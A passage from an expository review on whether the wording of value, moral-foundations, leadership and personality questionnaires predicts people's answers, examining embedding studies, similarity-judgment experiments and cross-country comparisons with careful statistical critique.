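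Embeddings tend to place opposites about as far apart as unrelated items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* therefore treats negative correlations as essential to reproducing the theory. The map itself can be drawn without them. Researchers often use an ordinal version of the method, which keeps only the ranking of the dissimilarities, so lowering every correlation by .30 would leave the map unchanged. For a circle to appear, conflicting values must be the least similar pairs, whatever the sign of their correlations. The theory does require negative correlations, because it predicts that people who care more than others about one value will care less than others about its opposite.

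### Counting value words

In an early test of the questionnaire's wording, reported in a supplement to their study, Fischer and colleagues used a dictionary rather than embeddings to count value words in the 57 items. The dictionary assigns 1,068 words to the ten original values. For example, "danger" counts towards security.

Most of the dictionary words in the items pointed to the value that the item was written to measure, including 9 of 14 in the security items and 11 of 17 in the universalism items. One error was the word "weak" in a universalism item, which counted towards power, presumably because the dictionary doesn't distinguish between protecting the weak and ruling over them.

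A map based on these counts did not reproduce the circle, probably because the items contained so few dictionary words. Those for achievement had only one or two. When most pairs of values share no words, benevolence appears equally far from stimulation, which is unrelated to it, and achievement, which is its opposite. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the items' wording reflects the circle.

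In their main study, Fischer and colleagues obtained more text for each item by having GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, elaborate on it five times. After they rotated the map based on word counts from these texts towards the theoretical map, the congruence was .84 for the first axis but only .41 for the second. Universalism had moved next to conformity and security, which also concern a person's relations with others. The 285 texts contain whatever the model associates with an item, so the study tests the associations of the item's words more than the wording itself.

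### The circle in embeddings

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* reports another attempt, with five embedding models. The researchers subtracted the average item embedding from each item's embedding, then averaged the three items for each value. They correlated the 19 resulting embeddings with one another and compared the 171 pairwise correlations with those from Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents, pooled across all 49 groups.

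The best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, had an accuracy of .74, which means 55% shared variance and a typical error about a third smaller. Only eight of the 171 pairs join two parts of the same original value, such as the two kinds of power, so the result depends much less on sorting items by topic than item-pair accuracies do. The reported 95% interval, .66 to .80, is probably too narrow because pairs that share a value are not independent.

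The map from this model is roughly circular. The three kinds of universalism lie close together and roughly opposite the two kinds of power, and self-direction lies opposite conformity. To compare the map with the one from people's answers, the researchers used Procrustes rotation, which shifts, turns, mirrors and rescales one map until it lies as closely as possible over the other. This is legitimate because a map of this kind has no fixed orientation. It can do little to force a match, because apart from the choice of a mirror image it adjusts only four numbers, while the 19 points have 38 coordinates. The table shows the congruence of the coordinates on each axis after rotation and the average internal consistency of the 19 values.

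| Source | Internal consistency | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | .77 | .88 | .82 |
| Gemini embedding model | .64 | .72 | .78 |
| Jina v3 | .67 | .37 | .78 |
| KaLM mini | .67 | .61 | .57 |
| mpnet-personality | .57 | .53 | .26 |
| People | .70 | – | – |

The figures in the paper's abstract come from the first row. Linq-Embed-Mistral was chosen beforehand because it led the open models on a general benchmark of sentence similarity, not simply because it did best here. But the Gemini model, chosen as the best closed model on the same benchmark, did noticeably worse. The other three did not convincingly recover the circle, so the structure is in the wording only in the sense that a sufficiently good model can extract it.

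The last model, which Wulff and Mata fine-tuned on people's answers to personality items, produced the worst map, although that training might have been expected to help. It is the smallest of the five models. Wulff and Mata also dropped the sign of the correlations, so the model learned to treat a strong negative correlation like a strong positive one, which would damage a circle more than any other error.

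The researchers also mention that the PVQ-RR is freely available on the internet, so the models' training data may have included it along with explanations of the theory. They don't consider this a crucial problem, because they gave the models no information about their aim and because the best model is of moderate size and performs well on many other tasks. The first reason is weak, since a published scoring key in the training data can affect a model's embeddings without any instructions. The other models presumably had the same chance of exposure to the questionnaire but did worse, so exposure alone is not enough to produce the circle, though it may still have helped. Newly written items for the same 19 values would be a better test.

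### Whether text is "on par" with people

The paper's title claims that embeddings recover the value dimensions "on par with human data". Part of the evidence is that the best model's internal consistency was .77, compared with .70 for people.

The measure is Cronbach's alpha. For three items that vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*),

so an alpha of .70 corresponds to an average correlation of about .44, and .77 to about .53. In people, this means that those who identify with one portrait tend to identify with the other two. In embeddings, it means only that the three sentences resemble one another. If a questionnaire printed the same sentence three times, the alpha of its embeddings would be a perfect 1, and nobody would have learned anything about values.

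If the aim is to reproduce people's answers, an alpha above the human figure is as much of an error as one below it. Linq-Embed-Mistral's alpha was higher than the human figure for 15 of the 19 values, while the other four models fell below the human average.

Wording predicts quite well which groups of items people will answer consistently. Humility had the lowest alpha in both the text (.46) and the answers (.47), and protection of nature had the highest (.92 and .83). The correlation between the two sets of 19 alphas, calculated from the published figures, is .81, or .70 without humility. The clearest exception is face, the wish to protect one's public image. Its items are rather dissimilar in the text (.53), but people answer them about as consistently (.68) as the items for an average value.

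Alpha also isn't evidence that the model found the 19 values, because the researchers supplied them. They used the scoring key to choose which three embeddings to average for each value, so the text determined only the values' positions relative to each other.

By the standard the paper cites, neither of its two coefficients is high enough for the two maps to count as equal, and one of them, .82, is below the usual range for fair similarity.

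The paper doesn't report whether wording matches the pooled answers about as closely as a new sample of people's answers would. A claim of parity would be more convincing if the match were that close. With 53,472 respondents, the sampling error of a correlation is only about .004, so chance in who responded can't explain the 45% of the variance that wording leaves unexplained. The researchers mention response styles, measurement error, biases in the training text and real differences between meaning and self-description as possible reasons, but they can't yet tell these apart.

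### Asking people what values mean

People can judge meaning more directly than embeddings measure it. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil judged how similar values were to one another, rather than how much they cared about them.

In the first study, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of 16 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, such as "wealth", "equality" and "obedient", on a slider from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar). This gave 120 pairs to rate; using all 57 values would have given 1,596, too many for anyone to judge attentively. Coelho and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair, used the averages to map the values, and measured how well the map fitted Schwartz's circle after Procrustes rotation. Values from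 opposing groups always lay on opposite sides of the map, and the fit was .86.

The slider has no negative half, so the students could rate two values as completely different but not as conflicting. The circle still appeared, which confirms that the map requires opposing values to be the least similar pairs, but not to have negative similarity scores.

The later studies varied the task. A fit of 1 would mean that the two maps coincide.

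| Study | Participants | Task | Fit to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 students | Rate pairs of 16 values | .86 |
| 2 | 111 British, 69 Brazilian | Rate pairs of the ten broader values, with definitions | .89 and .92 |
| 3 | 156 students | Compare 57 values with the ten broader ones | .80 |
| 4 | 107 adults | Compare 57 values with the four groups | .68 |
| 5 | 167 British, 86 Brazilian | Place 57 values on the theory's two dimensions | .73 and .72 |
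| 6 | 129 British adults | Sort 57 values into piles | .49 |
| 7 | 152 adults, mostly British | Arrange 57 values on a screen | .71 |

In studies 2 to 5, participants worked with categories from Schwartz's theory. In study 2 they read definitions he had written to distinguish his values, and in study 5 they first read a summary of the theory. These results show that people can apply the scheme, but not that they already think in its terms. Only studies 1, 6 and 7 asked about the values alone, and their fits range from .49 to .86.

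The high fits also come from the studies with the fewest points, where chance alone produces a better fit. By a rough calculation, two random maps reach a fit of about .4 after rotation if they have ten points, but less than .2 if they have 57. Even the .49 from the sorting task is therefore far better than chance. However, the reference map put all the values of a group in the same spot, so no real arrangement could have reached 1.

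Participants in the sorting task departed from the expected structure by tending to put self-transcendence and conservation values in one set of piles and self-enhancement and openness values in another. This separated values that concern other people from values that concern oneself. Conservation and self-transcendence also partly merged in the seventh study, and universalism moved towards conformity and security in the texts that ChatGPT wrote. The theory also recognises the division between self and others, but it appears to be stronger in the meanings of the values than in people's priorities. Coelho and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the piles, which is that some people make only a few large ones and so lose finer distinctions.

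The embeddings placed stimulation closer to hedonism than people's answers did, perhaps because English speakers describe exciting and enjoyable experiences in similar words. The deviation is small, since the two values are neighbours in the theory. Coelho and colleagues also mention an earlier Brazilian study in which the two values merged in people's ratings of importance, so the problem isn't unique to text.

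The seventh study comes closest to a direct comparison of meaning and importance. Participants arranged the 57 values on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meanings and the map drawn from the importance ratings had a fit of .74, which leaves about 45% of the spread of the points unmatched. One task may also have influenced the other, since someone who has just placed "wealth" next to "authority" might well rate them alike.

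Coelho and colleagues analysed each participant's arrangement separately and found that 90 of the 152 matched Schwartz's circle better than chance. The arrangements of more educated participants matched it somewhat better (*r* = .28), which may reflect a better command of abstract words.

### A weak link between meaning and importance

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, had 48 students rate the importance of values presented in pairs, then rate how closely the two values in each pair were related in meaning. Values with related meanings tended to receive similar importance ratings, as they should if meaning shaped priorities, but the correlation between relatedness and the difference in importance was only −.26, or 7% shared variance.

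That figure comes from 864 single judgments, each made by one person about one pair, whereas the maps rest on averages and correlations across a hundred people or more. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that half of the pairs have a response correlation of .50 and the other half −.30, and that a judge knows exactly which pairs are which. If ratings are normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 for every value, the difference between one person's two ratings has a standard deviation of

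√(2 × (1 − *r*)),

which is 1.00 for the first kind of pair and 1.61 for the second. Ignoring its direction, the difference will average .80 for the first kind and 1.29 for the second. But individuals scatter so widely around these averages that the judge's perfect knowledge would correlate with the single differences at only about .29. With these invented correlations, a result of .26 is close to the best that anyone could achieve.

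Pakizeh and colleagues' data support this explanation. They also correlated the differences in importance with the distance between the two values on Schwartz's circle, and found .07 in this experiment and .14 in another. If the −.26 showed that meaning has little to do with the structure of values, these smaller correlations would show that the circle has even less to do with it, but the circle was derived from ratings of importance.

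Differences in importance also depend on the average rating of each value, which does not affect correlations. Nearly everyone might rate "loyal" far above "ambitious", for example, whether or not the two ratings rise and fall together across respondents. The two maps can therefore match closely even if meaning and importance are only weakly linked in single judgments.

### Meaning and motivation

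Schwartz attributes the circle to motivation, because people can't easily pursue conflicting goals at once and so come to care about one more than the other. Pakizeh and colleagues suggested that respondents might instead consult their motives only for the first few values, then rate the rest by how their meanings relate to those already rated. The embeddings and the similarity judgments make this explanation harder to dismiss, because both produce much of the circle without anyone rating how important the values are to them.

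They don't show that respondents do this. The meanings of the words may have adapted to people's motives, so that people call power and equality dissimilar because they have seen how rarely anyone pursues both. The same conflict between motives would then shape both the language and the answers, and a match between them would not count against Schwartz.

Pakizeh and colleagues looked for evidence of motivation in response times. Participants rated the second value in a pair faster when it was compatible with or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated. This effect of distance on the circle remained after the researchers accounted for how closely related the values were judged to be in meaning, and they concluded that relations in meaning alone do not explain how values are connected in memory.

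The result supports motivation, but less strongly than it might seem. Each participant judged the relatedness of each pair only once, on a four-point scale, and controlling for such a rough measure removes only part of the influence of meaning. The question was also poorly suited to opposites. Freedom and obedience bring each other to mind much as hot and cold do, yet a participant asked whether they are "related in meaning" could reasonably answer no. Some of the remaining effect may therefore be due to meaning.

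Schwartz's theory also predicts that people who value stimulation will take more risks and keep fewer traditions. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Representations of Values and Behaviors*, review studies in which the frequency of such behaviours correlated with the matching values, strongly for tradition and stimulation but hardly at all for conformity. In three studies of their own, they asked 367 people in the UK how similar 40 everyday behaviours were to various values or to one another, and these judgments also produced a map broadly like Schwartz's. So even a correlation between a value and a behaviour could partly reflect similarity of meaning if people report the behaviour on a questionnaire. Observing what people do would give better evidence.

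Another way to separate the two is to keep the wording fixed and change the people. Coelho and colleagues suggest general practitioners as a hypothetical case. These doctors presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to succeed in their profession, so these values could be neighbours in their circle instead of opposites. An embedding model would predict the same circle for them as for the general public, because the items are the same. If their answers formed a different circle, the difference would have to come from the doctors.

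## Moral questionnaires and comparisons between countries

Psychologists have given the same moral questionnaires to people in dozens of countries. The questionnaires are based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, on which each culture builds its own morality. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are called "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are called "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

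The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-30, has six items for each foundation. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for example "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". For the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral judgments such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

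*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the 36-item MFQ-2, which drops the relevance ratings, uses new items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The last column of the table follows *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), which groups the foundations by how people answered in the original study.

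| Foundation | What it concerns | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | Individualizing |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Individualizing |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | Binding |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Binding |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate authorities and traditions | Binding |
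| Purity | Avoiding contamination of body and spirit | Binding |

### What the wording would predict

No published study appears to extract factors from the wording of either questionnaire and compare them with the factors in people's answers. The tests that Yanitski and Westbury describe concern other subjects, such as personality, psychiatric symptoms and character strengths. *The Meanings of Morality* comes closest, as it factor-analysed word vectors for moral terms and found a structure that partly matched moral foundations theory. But it analysed single words, whereas a questionnaire item is a whole statement that someone can accept or reject.

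We can't infer from the results for value questionnaires how well algorithms would predict answers to a moral questionnaire. The same algorithms predicted answers very well for a leadership survey but hardly at all for a personality inventory, and their accuracy for a moral questionnaire could fall anywhere in between.

Wording probably matters most for items that make nearly the same claim. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) reprints items from the English MFQ-2. Two of the care items describe compassion for people who are suffering as a virtue, and two of the equality items express support for equal incomes. The wording therefore predicts a strong correlation within each pair in any country, whatever people there think about compassion or incomes.

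People's answers are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited. *The immorality of too much money* reports Cronbach's alpha for the MFQ-2 in 20 nations. In Belgium it was .88 for both care and equality but only .68 for proportionality and purity. Each scale has six items, so these alphas imply an average correlation between items of about .55 for care and equality and about .26 for proportionality and purity. Near-paraphrases among the care and equality items could explain the difference, but Belgians may also have more coherent views on care and equality.

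Researchers already partly allow for overlapping items. Musa and colleagues, who plan to give a German MFQ-2 to about 1,200 people, will let their factor model include up to three extra links between items with "clear semantic overlap". Suppose both compassion items load .70 on the care factor. The factor then implies a correlation of .49 between them, and if the actual correlation is .65, the link accounts for the remaining .16. Researchers who add such links treat similarity between two items as a nuisance to be removed, even though they count similarity among all six care items as evidence for the foundation.

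Equality and proportionality would be a good test of the wording approach. Both concern who should get how much, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. In people's answers, however, equality groups with care, while proportionality groups with loyalty, authority and purity, the other binding foundations. Political outlook is an obvious explanation. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), an article on the study by Atari and colleagues, reports that conservatives scored higher on all four binding foundations and that liberals valued care and equality more.

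### Why loyalty, authority and purity go together

Standing by one's group, respecting authorities and avoiding disgusting acts are quite different topics, yet people who care about one tend to care about the others. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, print a table of correlations between the foundations. Their paper is about language models, but the table describes people: 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel, who answered in 2021. (Andersen and Dichas could not obtain meaningful correlations of this kind from the models.)

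| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .61 | | | |
| Loyalty | .37 | .30 | | |
| Authority | .18 | .08 | .67 | |
| Purity | .32 | .22 | .64 | .65 |

The correlation of .67 between loyalty and authority is higher than it looks, because neither scale is very reliable. Their alphas of .71 and .68 imply that two loyalty items correlated about .29 on average and two authority items about .26. If the items vary about equally, the average correlation between a loyalty item and an authority item was

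.67 × √(.29 × .26) / √(.71 × .68) = .27.

So a loyalty item correlated about as strongly with an authority item as with another loyalty item. The same calculation gives a similar result for care and fairness. A text model that sorts items by topic would presumably predict higher correlations within foundations than between them, but these Norwegians' answers hardly show such a difference.

A general tendency to agree with everything can't explain much of this, since it would also have raised the correlation between fairness and authority, which is only .08. Political outlook is a more likely explanation. If it were the only link between loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their correlations with political outlook, and each of these would have to be about .80 (.80 × .80 = .64). That is a high correlation to expect with a person's position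 between left and right. Musa and colleagues mention correlations of about .15 to .75 in earlier validation studies that related the foundations to other characteristics. Correlations with a broader attachment to tradition may come closer to .80. Atari and colleagues cite a British study which suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the structure of the MFQ-30.

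Religion is an even weaker sole explanation, at least in Ghana. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* reports that among about 1,050 trainee teachers there, religiosity correlated .19 with purity, .09 with loyalty and .07 with authority. If religiosity were the only source of the correlations between these foundations, those correlations would all be below .02.

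The items' wording might still predict the link. Newspapers mention flags, churches and respect for elders in the same articles, so an embedding model trained on such articles may represent these topics as similar. Someone would have to compute the similarities to find out.

### The same items in different countries

If a translation preserves the meaning of the items, and people's answers follow that meaning, the correlations between responses should have the same pattern in every country. A structure that recurs across countries could therefore reflect a universal moral psychology, or only the fact that everyone answered the same questionnaire. The same two explanations are possible for the value circle. Differences between countries are more informative, because wording alone cannot explain why the structure changes when the wording stays the same.

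Researchers look for such variation by testing measurement invariance, which has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in each country. Metric invariance means that the items' loadings are also equal. Scalar invariance means that people with the same standing on a foundation also give an item the same average rating in every country. Predictions based on wording don't cover average ratings, so only failures at the configural or metric level are evidence against those predictions.

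The MFQ-30 has failed many such tests. Iurino and Saucier gave a 20-item short form to people in 27 countries. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-factor model failed to converge, meaning the calculation never reached a solution. Atari and colleagues describe a comparison of Iran and the United States in which invariance failed at all three levels.

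But a model that fails in 27 countries may simply be wrong. If people everywhere distinguished loyalty from authority as little as the Norwegians did, a model with five separate factors would fit poorly in every country, even though the structure didn't vary at all. The five-factor model also fits poorly within single samples. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. They then built a model with seven foundations and replicated it in further samples. It divides loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and splits purity in two.

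Some of these problems may come from the items. Clan and country are different topics, so a text model might well predict that split. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once the factor model allowed for the difference between relevance ratings and judgments. The relevance items share a grammatical form as well as a rating scale, so embeddings might also separate them from the judgments for reasons unrelated to morality.

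To learn whether the structure varies, then, one has to compare countries with each other and not just with the theory. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019) did this for the short form in 30 societies and concluded that the five factors were stable. Atari and colleagues object that it divided the societies into only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Such a comparison can hide a good deal of variation. If loyalty and purity correlate .70 in one non-Western country and .30 in another, the average is .50, and the group will look just like a Western group in which the correlation is .50 everywhere. (The comparison of the value circle with embeddings has the same limitation, since *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* pooled the answers from all 49 cultural groups.)

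The comparison of Iran and the United States shows the variation most clearly. Among Americans, the items formed two separate clusters, one for care and fairness and one for loyalty, authority and purity. Among Iranians, all five foundations were densely connected. Identical wording cannot by itself explain both patterns. However, the researchers had difficulty translating some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural", so the wording may have differed slightly.

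The MFQ-2 was meant to work better across cultures than the original. In its main test, Atari and colleagues gave it to 3,902 people in 19 populations. They report that it was reliable and valid across these cultures, but that the relations between the foundations varied, as did which foundations were most influential. Both findings need some caution because the samples average only about 205 people. Even if two foundations correlated exactly .50 in every population, the correlations observed in 19 samples of this size would typically range from about .40 to .60.

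The stability comes partly from how the researchers chose the items. They started with 116 and tried them out in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China before the main test. They dropped two equality items, for instance, because the loadings were poor in at least one country. This is sensible for a questionnaire meant for use across cultures, but it removes some of the items on which cultures differ. PsyPost notes that respondents had to be educated enough to complete the survey online, so they may also have been more alike than their countries are.

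### Surveys that may miss culture

Arnulf and Larsen argue in *Culture Blind Leadership Research* (2020) that surveys can be insensitive to culture in principle. If answers correlate because the items overlap in meaning, then finding the same correlations in Norway and China shows only that the translation preserved that meaning. Managers in the two countries could still behave quite differently and affect their employees differently.

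To test this, they analysed 2,513 people's answers to a 45-item leadership questionnaire, across 11 samples. They measured the similarity of the items only in English and used it to predict the correlations between answers in each sample. The table shows seven of the samples.

| Respondents | Language of the questionnaire | Number | Variance explained by the English wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | English | 146 | 84% |
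| Norwegians | Norwegian | 1,226 | 79% |
| Norwegians | English | 180 | 66% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 235 | 54% |
| Chinese | English | 240 | 72% |
| Pakistanis | Urdu | 111 | 11% |
| Pakistanis | English | 108 | 43% |

Arnulf and Larsen attribute most of the differences to language. The Norwegians followed the predicted pattern less closely in English, which they presumably understood less well than Norwegian. A certified translator suggested that many Pakistanis who name Urdu as their native language grew up speaking Punjabi and may not read Urdu well, which would be a simpler explanation of the Urdu result than a striking cultural difference.

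Arnulf and Larsen also looked for a specifically Chinese pattern. The English wording explained 54% of the variance in the correlations for Chinese respondents who answered in Chinese. Adding samples from other countries raised this to 73%. Chinese respondents who answered in English added another 5%, which they treat as the most that culture could explain.

This ceiling seems too low. It excludes anything that the Chinese share with Koreans or Indians, and any pattern that appears only when people answer in Chinese, although Arnulf and Larsen expect culture to show most clearly in a person's native language. The analysis left 23% of the variance unexplained. The published regression statistics imply that the correlations in this sample had a standard deviation of about .30, so sampling error can account for roughly 5% of their variance at most. That leaves nearly a fifth of the variance,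 which may come from culture, the Chinese translation or the limits of rather crude text algorithms. This analysis can't separate them.

Even so, their main argument doesn't depend on the 5%. To the extent that a questionnaire's correlations follow from its wording, they can't reveal much about culture, even if cultures differ. Arnulf and Larsen suggest looking at score levels instead. The Norwegians in the moral survey, for instance, scored 5 to 7 points lower on the binding foundations than on care and fairness, on scales from 6 to 36. No analysis of the item texts could have shown this. Nobody seems to have measured whether the correlations in moral questionnaires depend on wording as heavily as those in leadership surveys.

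### When the structure differs

A difference between countries can also have causes other than culture, most obviously translation. Musa and colleagues had two people translate the MFQ-2 into German independently, merged the versions and had a third person, who didn't know the original, translate the result back into English. This procedure catches many errors, but it can miss an item that means something else to the people who answer it. Arnulf and Larsen give the example of "to judge a book by its cover". A literal Norwegian translation comes back into English intact, yet some Norwegian readers may take it to be about books.

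Response styles are harder to detect. Suppose that in two countries the foundations are unrelated, and each foundation explains 25% of the variance in each of its items. If a general tendency to agree explains another 20% in one country and 5% in the other, two six-item scales measuring different foundations will correlate .37 in the first and .12 in the second. A researcher might conclude that the foundations are more closely related in the first country, when people there are only more inclined to agree. Response style could partly explain the dense network among Iranians.

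In the leadership study, passive leadership correlated negatively with good outcomes among native English speakers, as the items' meaning would suggest, but slightly positively in the Urdu sample. The Urdu respondents may have agreed with most statements, perhaps because they didn't fully understand them, which would produce this result.

The text model can also create an apparent difference between countries. The algorithms in the leadership study worked on English, so they unsurprisingly predicted the answers of native English speakers best. A researcher could embed each translation with a multilingual model, but Aksoy points out that the training data for such models is often weighted towards English. Cross-encoders, for example, mostly predicted German speakers' answers better from English translations than from the German items. If wording predicts answers less well in Japan than in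 Britain, the reason may be that the model is worse at Japanese.

Comparing countries that share a language avoids both the translation problem and the problem with the text model, because respondents can read the same items. The study of 20 nations includes Argentina and Chile. *The immorality of too much money* reports alphas of .86 in Argentina and .89 in Chile for care, .84 and .81 for equality, and .70 and .76 for proportionality. These figures are similar, but they only measure how closely the items within a scale are related. Comparing the correlations between foundations would be more informative. If loyalty and purity were correlated in one of these countries but not in the other, neither the wording nor the text model could explain the difference, though response style still could.

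## Why wording predicts answers

Comparisons between countries can show that something besides wording shapes people's answers, but not why wording predicts the answers as well as it does. There are at least four possible explanations. Some concern the people who write or answer the items and others concern the text a model learned from, so they can easily all be true.

Arnulf and colleagues call their explanation the semantic theory of survey response. They think a respondent may begin by expressing a real attitude, but most later answers follow from what the items mean. Someone who gives "I like working here" a 5 is unlikely to give a 5 to "I will probably look for a new job in the next weeks", and can choose the second answer without thinking about the job again. Earlier authors had suggested that people work out answers this way in special circumstances, such as when they have no real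 opinion. Arnulf and colleagues claim this may be the basic mechanism behind correlations in surveys.

Alternatively, language may reflect which traits and values go together in people. If lively people tend to be talkative, the words for both traits will turn up in the same descriptions. Respondents could then answer each item separately from their own experience, and their answers would still match the patterns in the text.

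The people who write questionnaires may also produce the match between wording and answers. According to Yanitski and Westbury, writers usually draft a deliberately broad pool of items, try it out on respondents and keep the items that perform best. Suppose a writer drafts 20 items about sociability, but people's answers to only 15 of them correlate with each other. Grouping the items by topic would misplace the other five. Once the writer drops those five, grouping by topic makes no mistakes. Atari and colleagues dropped items from their moral questionnaire for this kind of reason. Writers also repeat themselves. Yanitski and Westbury found 11 pairs of redundantly worded items in the 50-item personality inventory, and both items in every pair belonged to the same domain.

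Finally, the text model may have seen the questionnaire, its scoring key or data from it.

All four explanations may apply to the two items about changing moods. The items have similar meanings, people really do differ in how much their moods change, the items' author presumably wrote two near-paraphrases on purpose, and websites list both under the same trait. In other cases the explanations make different predictions, and the table shows what to expect if only one of them were true.

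| Explanation | New items that nobody has selected | Problems that occur together but sound different | Behaviour and reports from acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents answer by meaning | Wording predicts answers | No link in the answers | Need not show the structure |
| Language records what goes together in people | Wording predicts answers | Link in the answers, and in the text if people write about them together | Show the structure |
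| Authors write and keep items that fit | Wording predicts poorly | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| The model has seen the questionnaire | Wording predicts poorly | Link in the text if the scoring key or data contain it | No clear prediction |

### One respondent at a time

In 2018, Arnulf and colleagues reanalysed the four datasets from their 2014 study person by person, covering 7,787 people. For each person and each pair of items, they calculated the product of the two ratings, which was meant to preserve the strength of the person's attitude, and the difference between the ratings, which was meant to remove it. Someone who answers 4 and 5 has a product of 20, and someone who answers 1 and 2 has a product of 2, but the difference is 1 for both.

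They then averaged both numbers across respondents. In all four datasets, the average differences matched both the response correlations and the similarity scores from the text better than the average products did. In the three work surveys, the response correlations were closer to the text scores than to either average. Arnulf and colleagues concluded that correlations filter out attitude strength as noise and mostly keep the meaning of the items.

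There is a less dramatic reason why the differences did better. If two items have the averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *r*, then

average product = *r* + *m*₁ × *m*₂,

average squared difference = 2 × (1 − *r*) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)².

If two popular items both average 4 and are uncorrelated, their average product is 16 and their average squared difference is 2. If two less popular items both average 2.5 and correlate .80, those figures are 7.05 and .40. The differences correctly indicate that the second pair is more closely related, but the products indicate the opposite because they mostly reflect how popular the items are. Arnulf and colleagues used absolute differences, which behave in much the same way as squared ones. The products would have done badly even if every respondent had reported a sincere attitude on every item.

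Correlations between items also depend on respondents' attitudes. The items' meaning can determine which ones rise and fall together, but only if respondents differ from one another. If half the respondents rate two items 5 and the other half rate both 1, the items correlate perfectly. If everyone rates both items 3, each person still gives the two items the same rating, but there is no correlation to explain because the ratings don't vary between people.

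The text scores matched the correlations better than numbers calculated from people's own ratings, but this is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the researchers had supplied the minus signs. In the leadership questionnaire, these signs identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations, while the other numbers were products of ratings, which are never negative.

In the study, the differences between people's ratings followed the text scores closely in the work surveys but only weakly in the personality inventory. Conscientious people and people low in openness followed the inventory's wording more closely, perhaps because they read more literally. But the researchers scored these traits from the same answers, so part of this link may come from the scoring itself. Someone who rates all the conscientiousness items highly automatically gives similar ratings to items that resemble each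 other.

### Simulated respondents

If answers follow from meaning, it should be possible to calculate them. Also in 2018, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen tried this with 153 employees of a Norwegian financial institution who had completed the 45-item leadership questionnaire. They deleted between 20% and 95% of the answers and had an algorithm fill in the gaps from the remaining answers and the similarity of the items. The more similar two items were, the less the algorithm let their ratings differ.

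The completed data closely resembled the originals in average scores, reliabilities and factor structure, even when 86% of the answers were simulated, leaving about six real answers per person. Without information about meaning, the same algorithm failed to reproduce the originals. A second, shorter questionnaire with a different sample gave similar results.

The simulation is an impressive demonstration of how redundant a leadership questionnaire can be, but the researchers used the same 153 respondents' answers to train the algorithm and to check it. They also supplied the minus signs again. A stricter test would train the algorithm on one group of people and simulate the answers of another.

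Even if an algorithm simulated survey answers perfectly, that wouldn't show that respondents arrive at their answers the way the algorithm does. A meteorologist can estimate a missing temperature from the readings in neighbouring towns without supposing that the towns copy each other. Similarly, if managers who inspire their staff also tend to listen to them, and this pattern is reflected in language, an algorithm can use an employee's rating of how inspiring a manager is to predict the rating for listening, even if the employee thought hard about the listening item alone.

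Arnulf and colleagues also cite a 2017 study whose results are hard for any theory based on meaning to explain. Andrew Maul replaced key words in questionnaire items with nonsense words, then used meaningless sentences, and finally gave people only a response scale with no item text. The answers still had acceptable statistical properties by the usual standards. People can't have based their answers to blank items on meaning, so some of the order in answers to ordinary questionnaires probably comes from habits such as preferring one part of the scale.

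### Why the personality inventory was different

In a 2014 study, wording explained almost nothing about answers to the NEO-FFI personality inventory, and the person-by-person analysis did not change that. Arnulf and colleagues suggested that such inventories cover a wide range of past behaviour, such as work habits and episodes of self-control. Respondents can answer these items from memory, whereas they answer a question about a manager's vision with an opinion, and opinions may be easier to derive from one another.

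This is a sensible idea, but the text algorithms probably also contributed to the problem, since later sentence embeddings recovered a good part of the structure of personality inventories. One bi-encoder even predicted the links between the NEO-FFI and a second inventory fairly well, which would hardly be possible if wording were irrelevant to how people answer the NEO-FFI.

It is still unclear whether items about behaviour are harder to predict. Yanitski and Westbury cite a 2026 study by Milano and colleagues in which embedding methods were more accurate than human judges at assigning short trait descriptions to the right trait, but less accurate when the items described behaviour. The comparison wasn't well controlled, because the items about behaviour came from a different inventory and differed in length, some models needed a translation from Italian, and only the judges had definitions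 of the traits.

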